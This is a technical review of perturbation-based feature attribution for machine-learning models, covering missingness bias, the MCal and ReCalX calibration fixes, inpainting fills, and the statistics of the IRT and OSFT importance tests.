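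Conditional and marginal sampling can give different importances however much data is used, because they estimate different quantities. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated a model that ignores one of two features with a correlation of 0.8 and uses the other. Over a whole dataset, the unused feature's true importance is 1.28 under conditional sampling and 0 under marginal sampling. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 examples, the conditional method found the feature significant every time, while the marginal method did so in 5% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Gnasso calls the choice between the methods "not a settled matter".

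Recent papers differ on which version of the Shapley value is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) defines any attribution that relies on inputs from outside the data distribution as invalid. Unless a Shapley value is reported with its replacement distribution, therefore, a user cannot tell whether a high score means that the model uses the feature.

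## Distortion from unrealistic inputs, and its remedies

Occlusion produces less realistic inputs than marginal sampling does, and this alone can change a network's answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when they black out other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. An attribution method that relied on such outputs would give high scores to tissue unrelated to the tumour.

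### Measuring missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions that comes from the way the user blanks out features. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by counting predicted classes. Let p(c) be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of altered inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln [ q(c) / p(c) ]

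where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose a model calls half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy". If the shares stay the same after masking, the bias is 0. If the model calls 72% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.10, and at 90% it is 0.37.

The measure compares only totals, so a model that swapped the two labels on every masked scan would still get a perfect 0. A value above 0 is not always a fault, either. If 60% of scans are healthy and a scan is completely covered, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of 0.51.

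### Black squares and "crossword puzzle"

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that masking can badly distort predictions on ordinary photographs. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of them. With half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions had drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

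The network starts to mistake photographs of unrelated things for mazes, which suggests a bias because the pattern of black squares explains this error better than missing content does. A fall in accuracy alone would not show a bias, since a photograph with half its content missing is harder to classify. Jain and colleagues also found that the network's predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

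They measured the drift by the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the predictions are spread evenly. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the KL measure equals ln K minus this entropy, so the two measures agree.

Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel left a similar bias. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also hides less information. Larger patches reduced it too, though only the very large ones did so clearly. Four other convolutional networks behaved much like ResNet-50.

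To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each photograph with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. They compared the lists of most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours, measuring agreement as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For ResNet-50, the agreement was close to that of random explanations. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two patches, an agreement of roughly 0.05.

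Some of this disagreement may come from LIME's random masks rather than the colours, because 1,000 runs is few for 196 patches. Repeating LIME with the same colour and comparing the results would show how much.

Agarwal and Nguyen had already seen a similar drift in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They collected 100,000 greyed-out copies of 200 photographs, and the classifier put about a fifth of them into three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. The original class often got a probability near zero whichever superpixels were grey. This leaves LIME's regression almost no signal to fit, so its map changes with each new set of random masks.

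### Training on masked inputs

If black patches mislead a network because it has never seen them, training it on images that contain them should help. Jain and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out. As patches were removed, it kept its original predictions for much longer than the standard network did. LIME also worked better on the second network. Removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed that network's predictions clearly faster than removing random ones, whereas on the standard network both changed predictions about as fast.

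Training a ResNet-50 with masking took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. It also requires the training data and the right to change the model, which a customer of a company's online service doesn't have. The more serious objection is that retraining produces a different network. If a hospital already uses the original network, an explanation of the retrained one may not hold for the original. This objection doesn't apply if the developer plans for masking from the start and deploys the mask-trained network.

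Mask training can also change which features get credit. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and a second feature agrees with the first 90% of the time. A network trained to reproduce this model's output with features missing would learn to use feature 2 whenever feature 1 was absent. At the input (1, 1) with feature 1 missing, it would output 0.9. The Shapley values for features 1 and 2 would be 0.3 and 0.2, the same as under conditional sampling, although the original model ignores feature 2. Using mask training therefore means choosing to have importance describe the data rather than the model. That choice is disputed, and users may not notice they have made it.

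### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer, unlike a convolutional network, doesn't need a complete grid of pixels. It turns each patch of the image, usually 16 pixels wide, into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove a region of the image by deleting its tokens and passing only the rest, with their original position codes, to those layers. If the region doesn't line up with the patches, they delete the token for every patch it touches, which removes slightly more than intended.

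ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, kept its predictions spread over the classes as tokens were removed. Its prediction for an image often stayed the same with large parts of the image missing, and when it did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Training the transformer with half of its tokens missing hardly changed this behaviour, so users can explain the original model without retraining it.

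Part of the advantage comes from the architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the transformer's input pixels instead of dropping tokens, the bias was larger but still much smaller than in ResNet-50. The LIME test with eight colours is also no evidence for token dropping. Token dropping uses no fill colour, so the explanations agree perfectly whether or not they are correct.

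Token dropping can't fade a region out gradually, which rules out learned masks like Fong and Vedaldi's. It also can't be used to explain convolutional networks, and it may not help every transformer. When Sridhar and colleagues made a transformer ignore the masked patches of brain scans, the bias was 0.140, compared with 0.118 when they blacked the patches out.

### Correcting the logits: MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the network and the fill alone and correct the logits afterwards. Their method, MCal, passes the logits z through an affine map,

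R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square matrix with one row and one column per class, and b holds one number per class. The user fits it as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on clean inputs and note the top class for each.
2. Mask some features of each input, run the model again and record the logits.
3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits for the masked input predict the class noted in step 1.

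Fitting W and b requires no true labels. For a model with four classes, they contain only 20 numbers, and fitting took at most five seconds in the timing tests. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. This guarantees the best affine map for the fitting objective, but not a good explanation.

The bias varies with the amount of masking, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate map for each masking rate, such as 10% or 20% of the features. They compared this version of MCal with other remedies on eight medical datasets, and the table gives the KL measure for each. "Other fill" means the average colour for images, deleted words for text and column averages for tables. "Retrained" models were trained on inputs with each feature masked half the time. "Built-in support" means the model skips masked patches or words, or uses its own method for missing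 table entries.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Other fill | Retrained | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (medical questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
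| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

On brain scans, retraining leaves about a tenth as much bias as MCal. MCal does better on chest X-rays, with a third of the retrained network's bias, and on breast tissue, with a fifth. Retraining barely helps the language model and slightly increases its bias on MedQA, where skipping the masked words removes most of the bias and MCal removes nearly all of it. On MedMCQA, only MCal reduces the bias substantially. MCal and retraining leave nearly equal bias on PhysioNet. On Breast Cancer, MCal brings the bias almost to zero, and on CTG it leaves half as much as retraining.

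Built-in support for missing values more than doubles the bias on the Breast Cancer and CTG datasets, probably because such support works well only if the model was trained on data with missing values. The "other fill" column is also erratic. For tabular data, Sridhar and colleagues describe both the uncorrected and the "other fill" procedures as filling in the mean, yet the results on Breast Cancer are 0.102 and 0.144. Differences of that size between results may therefore mean little.

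The comparison favours MCal because each of its maps specialises in one masking rate, while a single retrained model must handle all of them. With one map for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular models, retraining sometimes also beat MCal with separate maps for each rate.

It is less certain whether MCal improves the explanations. When Sridhar and colleagues kept only the brain-scan patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, the model retained more of its confidence with MCal. But they ran this test on the corrected model, which is trained to keep its original answer on masked scans. Even a random ranking might have done better after the correction, so the improvement doesn't show that MCal made the rankings more accurate.

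With many classes, the map becomes large and could overfit. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W alone would have a million entries. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large entries or keeping only the diagonal of W. MCal also needs logits, which some online services do not provide.

### Correcting the confidence: ReCalX

A model can assign a masked input to a sensible class but with far too much confidence. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) studies this error. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the probability of the leading class is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T =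 2.

ReCalX chooses a separate T for each level of perturbation, whereas the usual practice is to choose one T on clean inputs. It divides the scale from no features removed to all features removed into equal bins, typically about ten, and fits each bin's T on labelled examples with that share of features replaced. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples with 10 altered copies per level in their main experiments. When the explanation method runs the model, ReCalX uses the T fitted for the share of features missing.

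A single temperature T fitted to clean inputs can make calibration worse on perturbed ones. For a vision transformer with removed pixels set to zero, the largest calibration error at any perturbation level was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 0.306, while ReCalX lowered it to 0.008. For ResNet-50, temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.418 to 0.181, and ReCalX reduced it to 0.013. ReCalX helped least on a tabular credit dataset, where one network's error fell only from 0.083 to 0.077.

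Decker and colleagues also prove why calibration matters for importance over a whole dataset. Let v(S) be the amount by which the features in S reduce the model's average loss, compared with replacing everything. If the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, then

v(S) = B + I(S) − C(S)

Here B measures how far the model's output is from the true class frequencies when every feature is replaced. I(S) is the information the output carries about the true class when the model sees only S, and C(S) is the calibration error in that case. Two sets of features that carry equal information can get different scores if the model is overconfident with one set and not the other. Correcting the confidence removes this difference.

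Their second theorem covers explanations of single predictions but guarantees very little. It limits the average squared error of the attribution scores to 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)), where C is the largest calibration error and δ is the chance that the limit fails. At 95% certainty the square root alone is 4.9, but the squared error can never exceed 4, because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

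The experiments are more persuasive. On electricity-market data, Decker and colleagues removed the three features with the highest average Shapley values and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. On ImageNet, ReCalX also made explanations less sensitive to small changes in the input. For LIME on DenseNet121 with zero fill, the largest change in the explanation fell from 1.65 to 1.10, but for leave-one-out scores on the same network it fell only from 0.777 to 0.776. Stability is desirable, but it isn't enough to make an explanation useful, because a map that never changed would also be stable.

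ReCalX can't correct the drift towards "maze". Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the top class, so the class frequencies in the KL measure stay the same. Ordinary temperature scaling has the same limitation. In the experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, it reduced the bias on chest X-rays only from 0.170 to 0.165.

### Is the corrected model still the model being explained?

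Decker and colleagues argue that ReCalX is faithful to the original model because it preserves both the order of the classes and the information in the output. MCal guarantees less, because its matrix can mix the logits of different classes and so change the predicted class on a masked input, which it must do to undo the drift. Both methods leave the network's weights frozen, and the corrected model can use only what is already in the logits. Unlike mask training, neither method can make the network use a feature it ignores.

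A feature that the model ignores can still get a nonzero score, because both methods choose the correction from the number of missing features. Suppose removing such a feature moves the input into a bin where T is 2 instead of 1. The logits do not change, but the probability in the two-class example above falls from 0.98 to 0.88, so the feature appears to contribute 0.10. Using a single correction for all levels of missingness would avoid this, but would fit each level less well.

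The correction probably affects rankings less than scores. Leave-one-out scores usually all involve the same share of missing features, so they receive the same correction. For a Shapley value, every feature is equally likely to be the one that crosses into a new bin. A user who needs only a ranking can therefore tolerate such a correction more easily than an auditor who treats any nonzero score as proof that the model uses a forbidden feature.

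ReCalX also fits its temperatures to the true labels, whereas MCal fits its map to the model's own predictions. After ReCalX, a probability for a masked input reflects how often the model is right about such inputs. This is useful for finding informative features, but the explanation then reflects the data as well as the model. The drawback of MCal's target is that it treats every change of class as an error to correct, even when the masked features were the real evidence for the original class.

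### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting changes only the input, not the model being explained. Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainting network called DeepFill to replace the grey or blurred fill with generated content in three existing methods: a sliding patch, LIME, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks.

One of their examples, a photograph of a freight car, shows how much the fill can matter. ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 on the original photograph. When they greyed out much of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. When they filled the same areas with generated background instead, it was 0.898. The grey fill made the background look essential to the prediction, although the result with the generated fill suggested that it barely mattered.

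The same problem appears with a single grey square. On 1,000 photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen measured the change in probability when a 53-pixel square lay completely outside the object's bounding box. The change averaged 0.09 with a grey square and 0.04 with an inpainted one. The network may use some of that background, but the difference must come from the fill.

To test how well each fill removes an object, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes and had another network classify the species. It correctly classified 92.3% of the intact photographs, 26.4% of those filled with blur, 13.3% of those filled with grey and 8.9% of those filled by inpainting. Blurred and grey fills leave the bird's outline visible. Random noise reduced accuracy further, to 4.4%, so inpainting's advantage over noise is that it looks more realistic, not that it removes more of the bird.

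The resulting maps were modestly better. To test whether a map located the main object, Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around its highest values and compared it with the object's true bounding box. Inpainting lowered LIME's error rate from 28.05% to 26.55%. It lowered the sliding patch's from 41.9% to 38.95%, still about the same as the error rate from drawing the box around the whole image. For the learned masks, most of the improvement came from simplifying the method, which lowered the error rate from 29.35% to 24.4%. Adding inpainting lowered it further to 24.03%.

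### Objects that come back

An earlier method, FIDO-CA by Chang and colleagues, had also combined learned masks with inpainting. As Agarwal and Nguyen describe it, FIDO-CA uses Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but with inpainting instead of blur outside the preserved region. The inpainter, DeepFill, therefore often had to generate the whole background around an object, which it had not learned to do. In photographs of birds, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings, so the filled area contained new evidence for the class when it was supposed to contain none.

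Agarwal and Nguyen switched to the deletion game, in which the inpainter usually has to extend the background over an object, which it does well. On the box test, their error rate was 24.03% and FIDO-CA's was 27.9%. Since their version without inpainting also did better than FIDO-CA, the switch can't explain the whole difference.

Better inpainters can create a new problem by restoring the feature that was masked. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduced LILI, a version of LIME that replaces DeepFill with a newer network, LaMa. In one photograph they masked a superpixel containing three rose hips. The superpixel did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa used the traces left at the border to rebuild the rose hips almost perfectly. The classifier still recognised them, so removing the most important part of the image appeared to have no effect.

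Their remedy is to expand the mask by a few pixels in every direction before inpainting. Expanding it by 8 pixels hid the traces, LaMa filled the area with background, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

Whether the rebuilt rose hips were a mistake depends on what the user wants to measure. An inpainter approximates conditional sampling, and when red fruit surrounds the gap, more red fruit is the most plausible filling. The same thing happened when Agarwal and Nguyen slid an inpainted patch over the freight car. DeepFill completed the car, and the probability stayed at 0.840. That result is a reasonable measure of what the patch adds to the rest of the image, but a poor measure of whether the classification depends on the car. Expanding the mask brings the method closer to measuring that dependence, but it also removes pixels from neighbouring superpixels, so each superpixel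 gets some credit for what lies next to it.

The overall benefit of expansion is small. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the areas that each map marked as important, and scored the map by how small the crop was and how confidently the network recognised it. Lower scores are better. LILI averaged −1.77 without expansion, −1.82 with 3 pixels, −1.73 with 5 and −1.69 with 8, and ordinary LIME averaged −1.63. The 8-pixel expansion that removed the rose hips was the worst LILI setting on average. Scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than one point, so 100 photographs are too few to choose between these settings.

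Lindl and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from real photographs, using the internal activations of an image classifier. LaMa's images scored 6.7, those filled with plain colour 30.5 and DeepFill's 56.5, where lower means closer to real photographs. By this measure DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with plain colour, so realism may not be why Agarwal and Nguyen got better maps with DeepFill.

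Lindl and colleagues also tested stability by computing ten explanations of each photograph with different random masks and measuring how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, that DeepFill made LIME more consistent. The fill used in ordinary LIME may explain the conflict, because Agarwal and Nguyen compared DeepFill with uniform grey, while Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own average colour, a much milder change. Inpainting also adds a source of variation, since the content generated for one superpixel depends on which others are missing.

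LILI takes about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME. Diffusion models can produce more realistic images but are far slower. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, and cite a speed of 50,000 images in five days on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 1,000 altered images for a single LIME explanation would take about 2.4 hours. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend such edits for investigating particular failures, not for routine use.

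Their model detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. When they replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 photographs, the model detected nothing in 36 of them. They report that average confidence in the other eight fell from 0.696 to 0.108. However, 0.108 is consistent with an average over all 44 photographs, counting no detection as zero. If so, the remaining detections had an average confidence of about 0.59, which is still fairly high.

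Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also pasted the original seals onto 15 generated backgrounds, including deserts and offices. The detector missed the seals in only 6.4% of the 660 pictures, but in nearly a third of those with a beach background. They conclude that the detector relies on the animals' shape and hardly at all on the scene. The removals and the new backgrounds both support this, though a seal in an office is an unrealistic input even when the picture is well made.

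Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and in the other 24 it removed the seal without adding a boat. The detector identified half of the plausible boats as seals, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that it confuses the textures and contours of the two. But Stable Diffusion had to draw each boat inside a seal-shaped hole, and two replacements that looked alike could get opposite results, so the error may lie in the generated boats rather than the detector. Running the detector on real drone photographs of boats would show which explanation is right.

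## Testing whether a feature matters: the Interpretability Randomization Test and the One-Shot Feature Test

The methods so far score each feature but give no rule for deciding which scores are large enough to report. If replacing a patch lowers the "dog" logit by 0.3, the patch may matter, or the logit may vary that much whenever any patch changes. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) redraw a feature from a replacement distribution and test whether the original output is surprising compared with the outputs after the redraw. Their two procedures, the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) and the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), return a list of features and are meant to limit the share of false positives in it.

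### Null hypotheses, p-values and false discoveries

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim of no effect that the test tries to reject. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the "dog" logit of a photograph is 4, and only 2% of plausible replacements for the head patch give a logit of 4 or more. If the null hypothesis is that the original head is another draw from those replacements, the p-value is 0.02, which is evidence against that hypothesis.

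Testing many features against a fixed p-value cutoff produces false positives. If 100 irrelevant patches each have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, about five will fall below the cutoff by chance. Burns and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the features reported as important. An FDR of 0.2 means that, averaged over many uses of the test, a fifth of the reported features are false positives. The share counts as zero when the test reports no features, so if no feature is important, the FDR is the chance that the test reports any.

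A test could keep its FDR at zero by reporting nothing, so it also needs power, the expected share of truly important features that it reports.

### What the null hypothesis says

The older conditional randomization test uses a more familiar null hypothesis, conditional independence, which states that a feature carries no further information about the response once the other features are known. Burns and colleagues consider this hypothesis unsuitable for explaining a network, because the output of a dense network depends at least slightly on every input feature. The hypothesis would then be false for every feature, and knowing this would not help explain a prediction.

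They ask instead whether the value that a feature has in this input produces an unusual output. Let S be the features under test, x₋S the rest of the input and Q the replacement distribution, which may depend on x₋S. The null hypothesis is

H₀: T(f(X)) ⪯ T(f(X̃_S, x₋S))

where X is a real input and X̃_S is a draw from Q. The test statistic T turns the output into one number, such as the "dog" logit, with high values counting as extreme. The symbol ⪯ means that, for every number u, the left side exceeds u no more often than the right side does.

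The hypothesis allows many possible distributions for the left side, but Burns and colleagues can sample from only one of them, the case where the two sides have the same distribution. Sampling from this case is enough because it makes high values of T more likely than any other case the hypothesis allows. A value of T that is improbably high when the distributions are equal would be at least as improbable in the other cases.

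Burns and colleagues leave the choice of Q to the user, but they recommend replacements that could occur in real data.

### The Interpretability Randomization Test

The IRT takes N features or groups of features, a number of draws K and a target FDR α:

1. Run the model on the intact input and compute the test statistic t.
2. Draw a replacement for the first feature from Q, leaving the others as they are. Run the model and compute the new statistic t̃.
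3. Repeat step 2 until there are K values of t̃, and count how many are at least as large as t.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + count)/(K + 1).
5. Do the same for every other feature.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the N p-values and report the features that pass.

The IRT uses the same draws as prediction difference analysis, but it ranks the original output among the new outputs instead of subtracting their average. In a two-class model, logits and probabilities give the same p-values because the test uses only ranks.

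The ones added in step 4 prevent p-values of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how such values produce false positives. If the null hypothesis is true and ties are impossible, the original output is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(K + 1). When it does, the p-value without the added ones is count/K = 0, which stays zero after any later correction. In the paper's example, 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each produce about 30 such zeros even if no gene has an effect. With 100 irrelevant features and K = 100, there would be about one.

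The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, and rejects the null hypothesis for the first k. Suppose five patches have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.11, 0.40 and 0.75, and α is 0.2. The limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the procedure reports the first three patches. The patch at 0.11 is reported only because two others have smaller p-values. If it were the only patch with a small p-value, its limit would be 0.04 and the procedure would report no patches.

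Whether the IRT reports a feature as important depends on which other features the user tests. Adding a hundred patches of plain background makes every other patch less likely to be reported.

The procedure controls the FDR if the tests are independent or have a broad kind of positive dependence, in which small p-values tend to occur together. For arbitrary dependence, Burns and colleagues point to the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which divides the target α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With 100 features this sum is 5.19, so an α of 0.2 becomes 0.039.

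### How many draws the IRT needs

The number of draws, K, limits how small a p-value can be. With K = 100, which Burns and colleagues used in their simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. For 100 features and a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most 0.002k, a limit that first exceeds 0.0099 at k = 5. The IRT therefore reports at least five features or none. Five are enough only if they all have the smallest possible p-value. If the smallest p-value observed is 2/101, at least ten features are needed. If a single patch decided a photograph's label, the test would report nothing, however large that patch's effect.

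To report a single feature out of 100, the IRT needs 1/(K + 1) to be at most 0.002, so K must be at least 499, which takes 49,900 runs of the model. An image of 196 patches needs 979 draws per patch, or 191,884 runs. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, explain that Benjamini–Hochberg usually doesn't remove the need for this many draws, because the user has to plan for the case where only one p-value is small. These numbers are minimums, and *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends making the number of draws per hypothesis 100 times the number of hypotheses, which keeps the relative error of the smallest relevant p-values near 10%. With 100 features, that is 10,000 draws per feature and a million runs.

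A few extra draws can even reduce power, an effect that *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) studies. With a single feature and a cutoff of 0.05, 19 draws are enough to reject if none reaches the original output, since the p-value is then 1/20, or exactly 0.05. With 20 draws, the test still rejects only if none reaches it, because one that did would raise the p-value to 2/21, or about 0.095. The extra draw therefore makes rejection less likely. In the example with 100 features, 99 draws would similarly have been slightly better than 100.

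Fischer and colleagues reduce the number of draws by stopping early. A draw is a loss if its output is at least as high as the original. Their simplest rule stops testing a feature after a fixed number h of losses. The user can also stop sooner, after t draws with L losses, and report a p-value of h/(t + h − L), which assumes that all further draws would be losses. With h = 10, an unimportant patch for which half the draws are losses stops after about 20 draws. If 30 features out of 100 are clearly important, each needs a p-value of only 0.06, which a feature with no losses reaches after 157 draws. Fischer and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR with this rule if the underlying p-values are independent or positively dependent in the sense above. If only one feature is important, it still needs 4,990 draws with h = 10, or 499 with h = 1.

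### The One-Shot Feature Test

Burns and colleagues considered thousands of draws per feature intractable when each one comes from a large generative model. The OSFT therefore makes one draw per feature. It computes

zᵢ = t − t̃ᵢ

which is positive if the redraw lowered the output. A single difference can't give a useful p-value, so the OSFT compares the features with each other. If a feature is irrelevant, its difference should be as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The idea comes from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which introduced artificial copies of variables, called knockoffs, as a comparison for the real ones.

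The knockoff threshold is the smallest z* for which

(1 + number of zᵢ ≤ −z*) / (number of zᵢ ≥ z*) ≤ α

and the OSFT reports every feature with zᵢ ≥ z*. Suppose ten patches change the logit by

6.0, 4.1, 3.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2

and α is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.9 there are six positive differences and no negative ones, so the ratio is 1/6 and the threshold passes. At 0.7 the first negative difference enters, the ratio rises to 2/6 and the threshold fails. No lower threshold passes either, so the OSFT reports six patches.

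Since the numerator is at least 1, the denominator must be at least 1/α. At α = 0.2, the OSFT therefore reports at least five features or none. If the 1.8 in the example had been −1.8, the largest four differences would give a ratio of 1/4, which is above 0.2, and every lower threshold would give a larger ratio. The test would report no features, not even the patch that lowered the logit by 6.

As described, both tests detect features that raise the output. To detect features that change it in either direction, the IRT can use both ends of the ranking. The OSFT has no ranking for an individual feature, so it uses the output Ȳ of a second draw as a centre, with T(Y) = (Y − Ȳ)², which takes two draws per feature instead of one.

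### When the signs are not coin flips

The proof that the OSFT controls the FDR requires the signs of the differences zᵢ for irrelevant features to behave like independent fair coin flips, the same condition that *Panning for Gold* (2016) uses for this threshold. Independent features don't guarantee this, contrary to what Burns and colleagues say. The differences for one input all contain the same t, so they can be dependent even if the features are independent.

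For example, let 100 features be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the fractional part of their sum, and let Q be the same uniform distribution. Redrawing any one feature gives a new output that is also uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the original output. All the null hypotheses are true, because every original value is a draw from Q. But if the original output is 0.9, about 90% of the differences are positive, including every difference larger than 0.1 in absolute value. The OSFT then reports dozens of features. With a target FDR of 0.2, it reports at least one feature for about 48% of inputs. Every reported feature is a false discovery, so the FDR is about 0.48.

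The IRT does better here. At an output of 0.9, every feature gets a p-value near 0.1, and Benjamini–Hochberg selects them all. But it does so only when the original output is among the highest 20% or so, which keeps the FDR at or below 0.2. The p-values are positively dependent, and the procedure remains valid under that dependence.

Zhang (2026), in *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence*, proves that the contrast is general. If all the null hypotheses are true and the scores are normally distributed with the same positive correlation, the FDR of the knockoff threshold tends to one half as the number of features grows. This holds even for a correlation of 0.01, although convergence is slow when the correlation is small. Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid for the corresponding one-sided p-values. Zhang also shows that a stricter formula cannot repair the threshold for targets below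 one half. Any rule that uses only the two counts, and treats more positives as stronger evidence and more negatives as weaker evidence, either fails for some positively dependent scores or never reports anything. In genuine knockoffs, exchanging one irrelevant variable with its copy reverses the sign of that variable's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, but in the OSFT the exchange changes t, and therefore every other difference, unless the model adds up separate effects of the features.

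Burns and colleagues offer a second guarantee for tests that pool several independent inputs, such as different photographs. If no input has more than N tested features, the FDR is at most Nα. This bound is N times as large as the first, though they call it "slightly looser", and it is uninformative above 1 because the FDR cannot exceed 1. With pooling, the differences no longer all share one t, which probably makes a failure as severe as the one above less likely. Pooling also applies one threshold to all the photographs, so whether the OSFT reports a patch in one of them can depend on the others in the batch.

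### Results on synthetic data

Burns and colleagues tested both procedures on artificial data, where they could determine which null hypotheses were true. Each feature came from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 with probability 0.3. Otherwise it came from an uninteresting distribution, which they also used as Q. In the independent version, the uninteresting distribution had a mean of 0. In the correlated version, its mean was a weighted sum of all the earlier features. They used two models:

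- The discontinuous model has 100 features in 50 pairs. A pair adds a positive weight to the output if both of its values are at least 3 in size, and adds nothing otherwise.
- The neural network has 25 features and had learned, almost without error, to add up their absolute values.

A feature of the network counts as important if it was drawn from the distribution with a mean of 4. In the discontinuous model, its partner must also have a magnitude of at least 3. The table gives the FDR followed by the power, both at a target FDR of 0.2.

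| Test | Discontinuous model, independent features | Network, independent features | Discontinuous model, correlated features | Network, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided IRT | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.129 / 0.716 |
| Two-sided IRT | 0.002 / 0.392 | 0.137 / 0.913 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.130 / 0.641 |
| One-sided OSFT | 0.006 / 0.836 | 0.212 / 0.962 | 0.073 / 0.025 | 0.142 / 0.611 |
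| Two-sided OSFT | 0.006 / 0.833 | 0.189 / 0.910 | 0.044 / 0.004 | 0.143 / 0.605 |

The FDR exceeds the target only once, at 0.212 for the one-sided OSFT on the network with independent features. The theorem should nearly apply there, because the effects of the features add up. The excess may be due to chance or to small errors in what the network learned. The one-sided IRT's FDR of 0.139 in the same column is about what theory predicts. With independent tests, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below α times the share of true null hypotheses, which is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 here.

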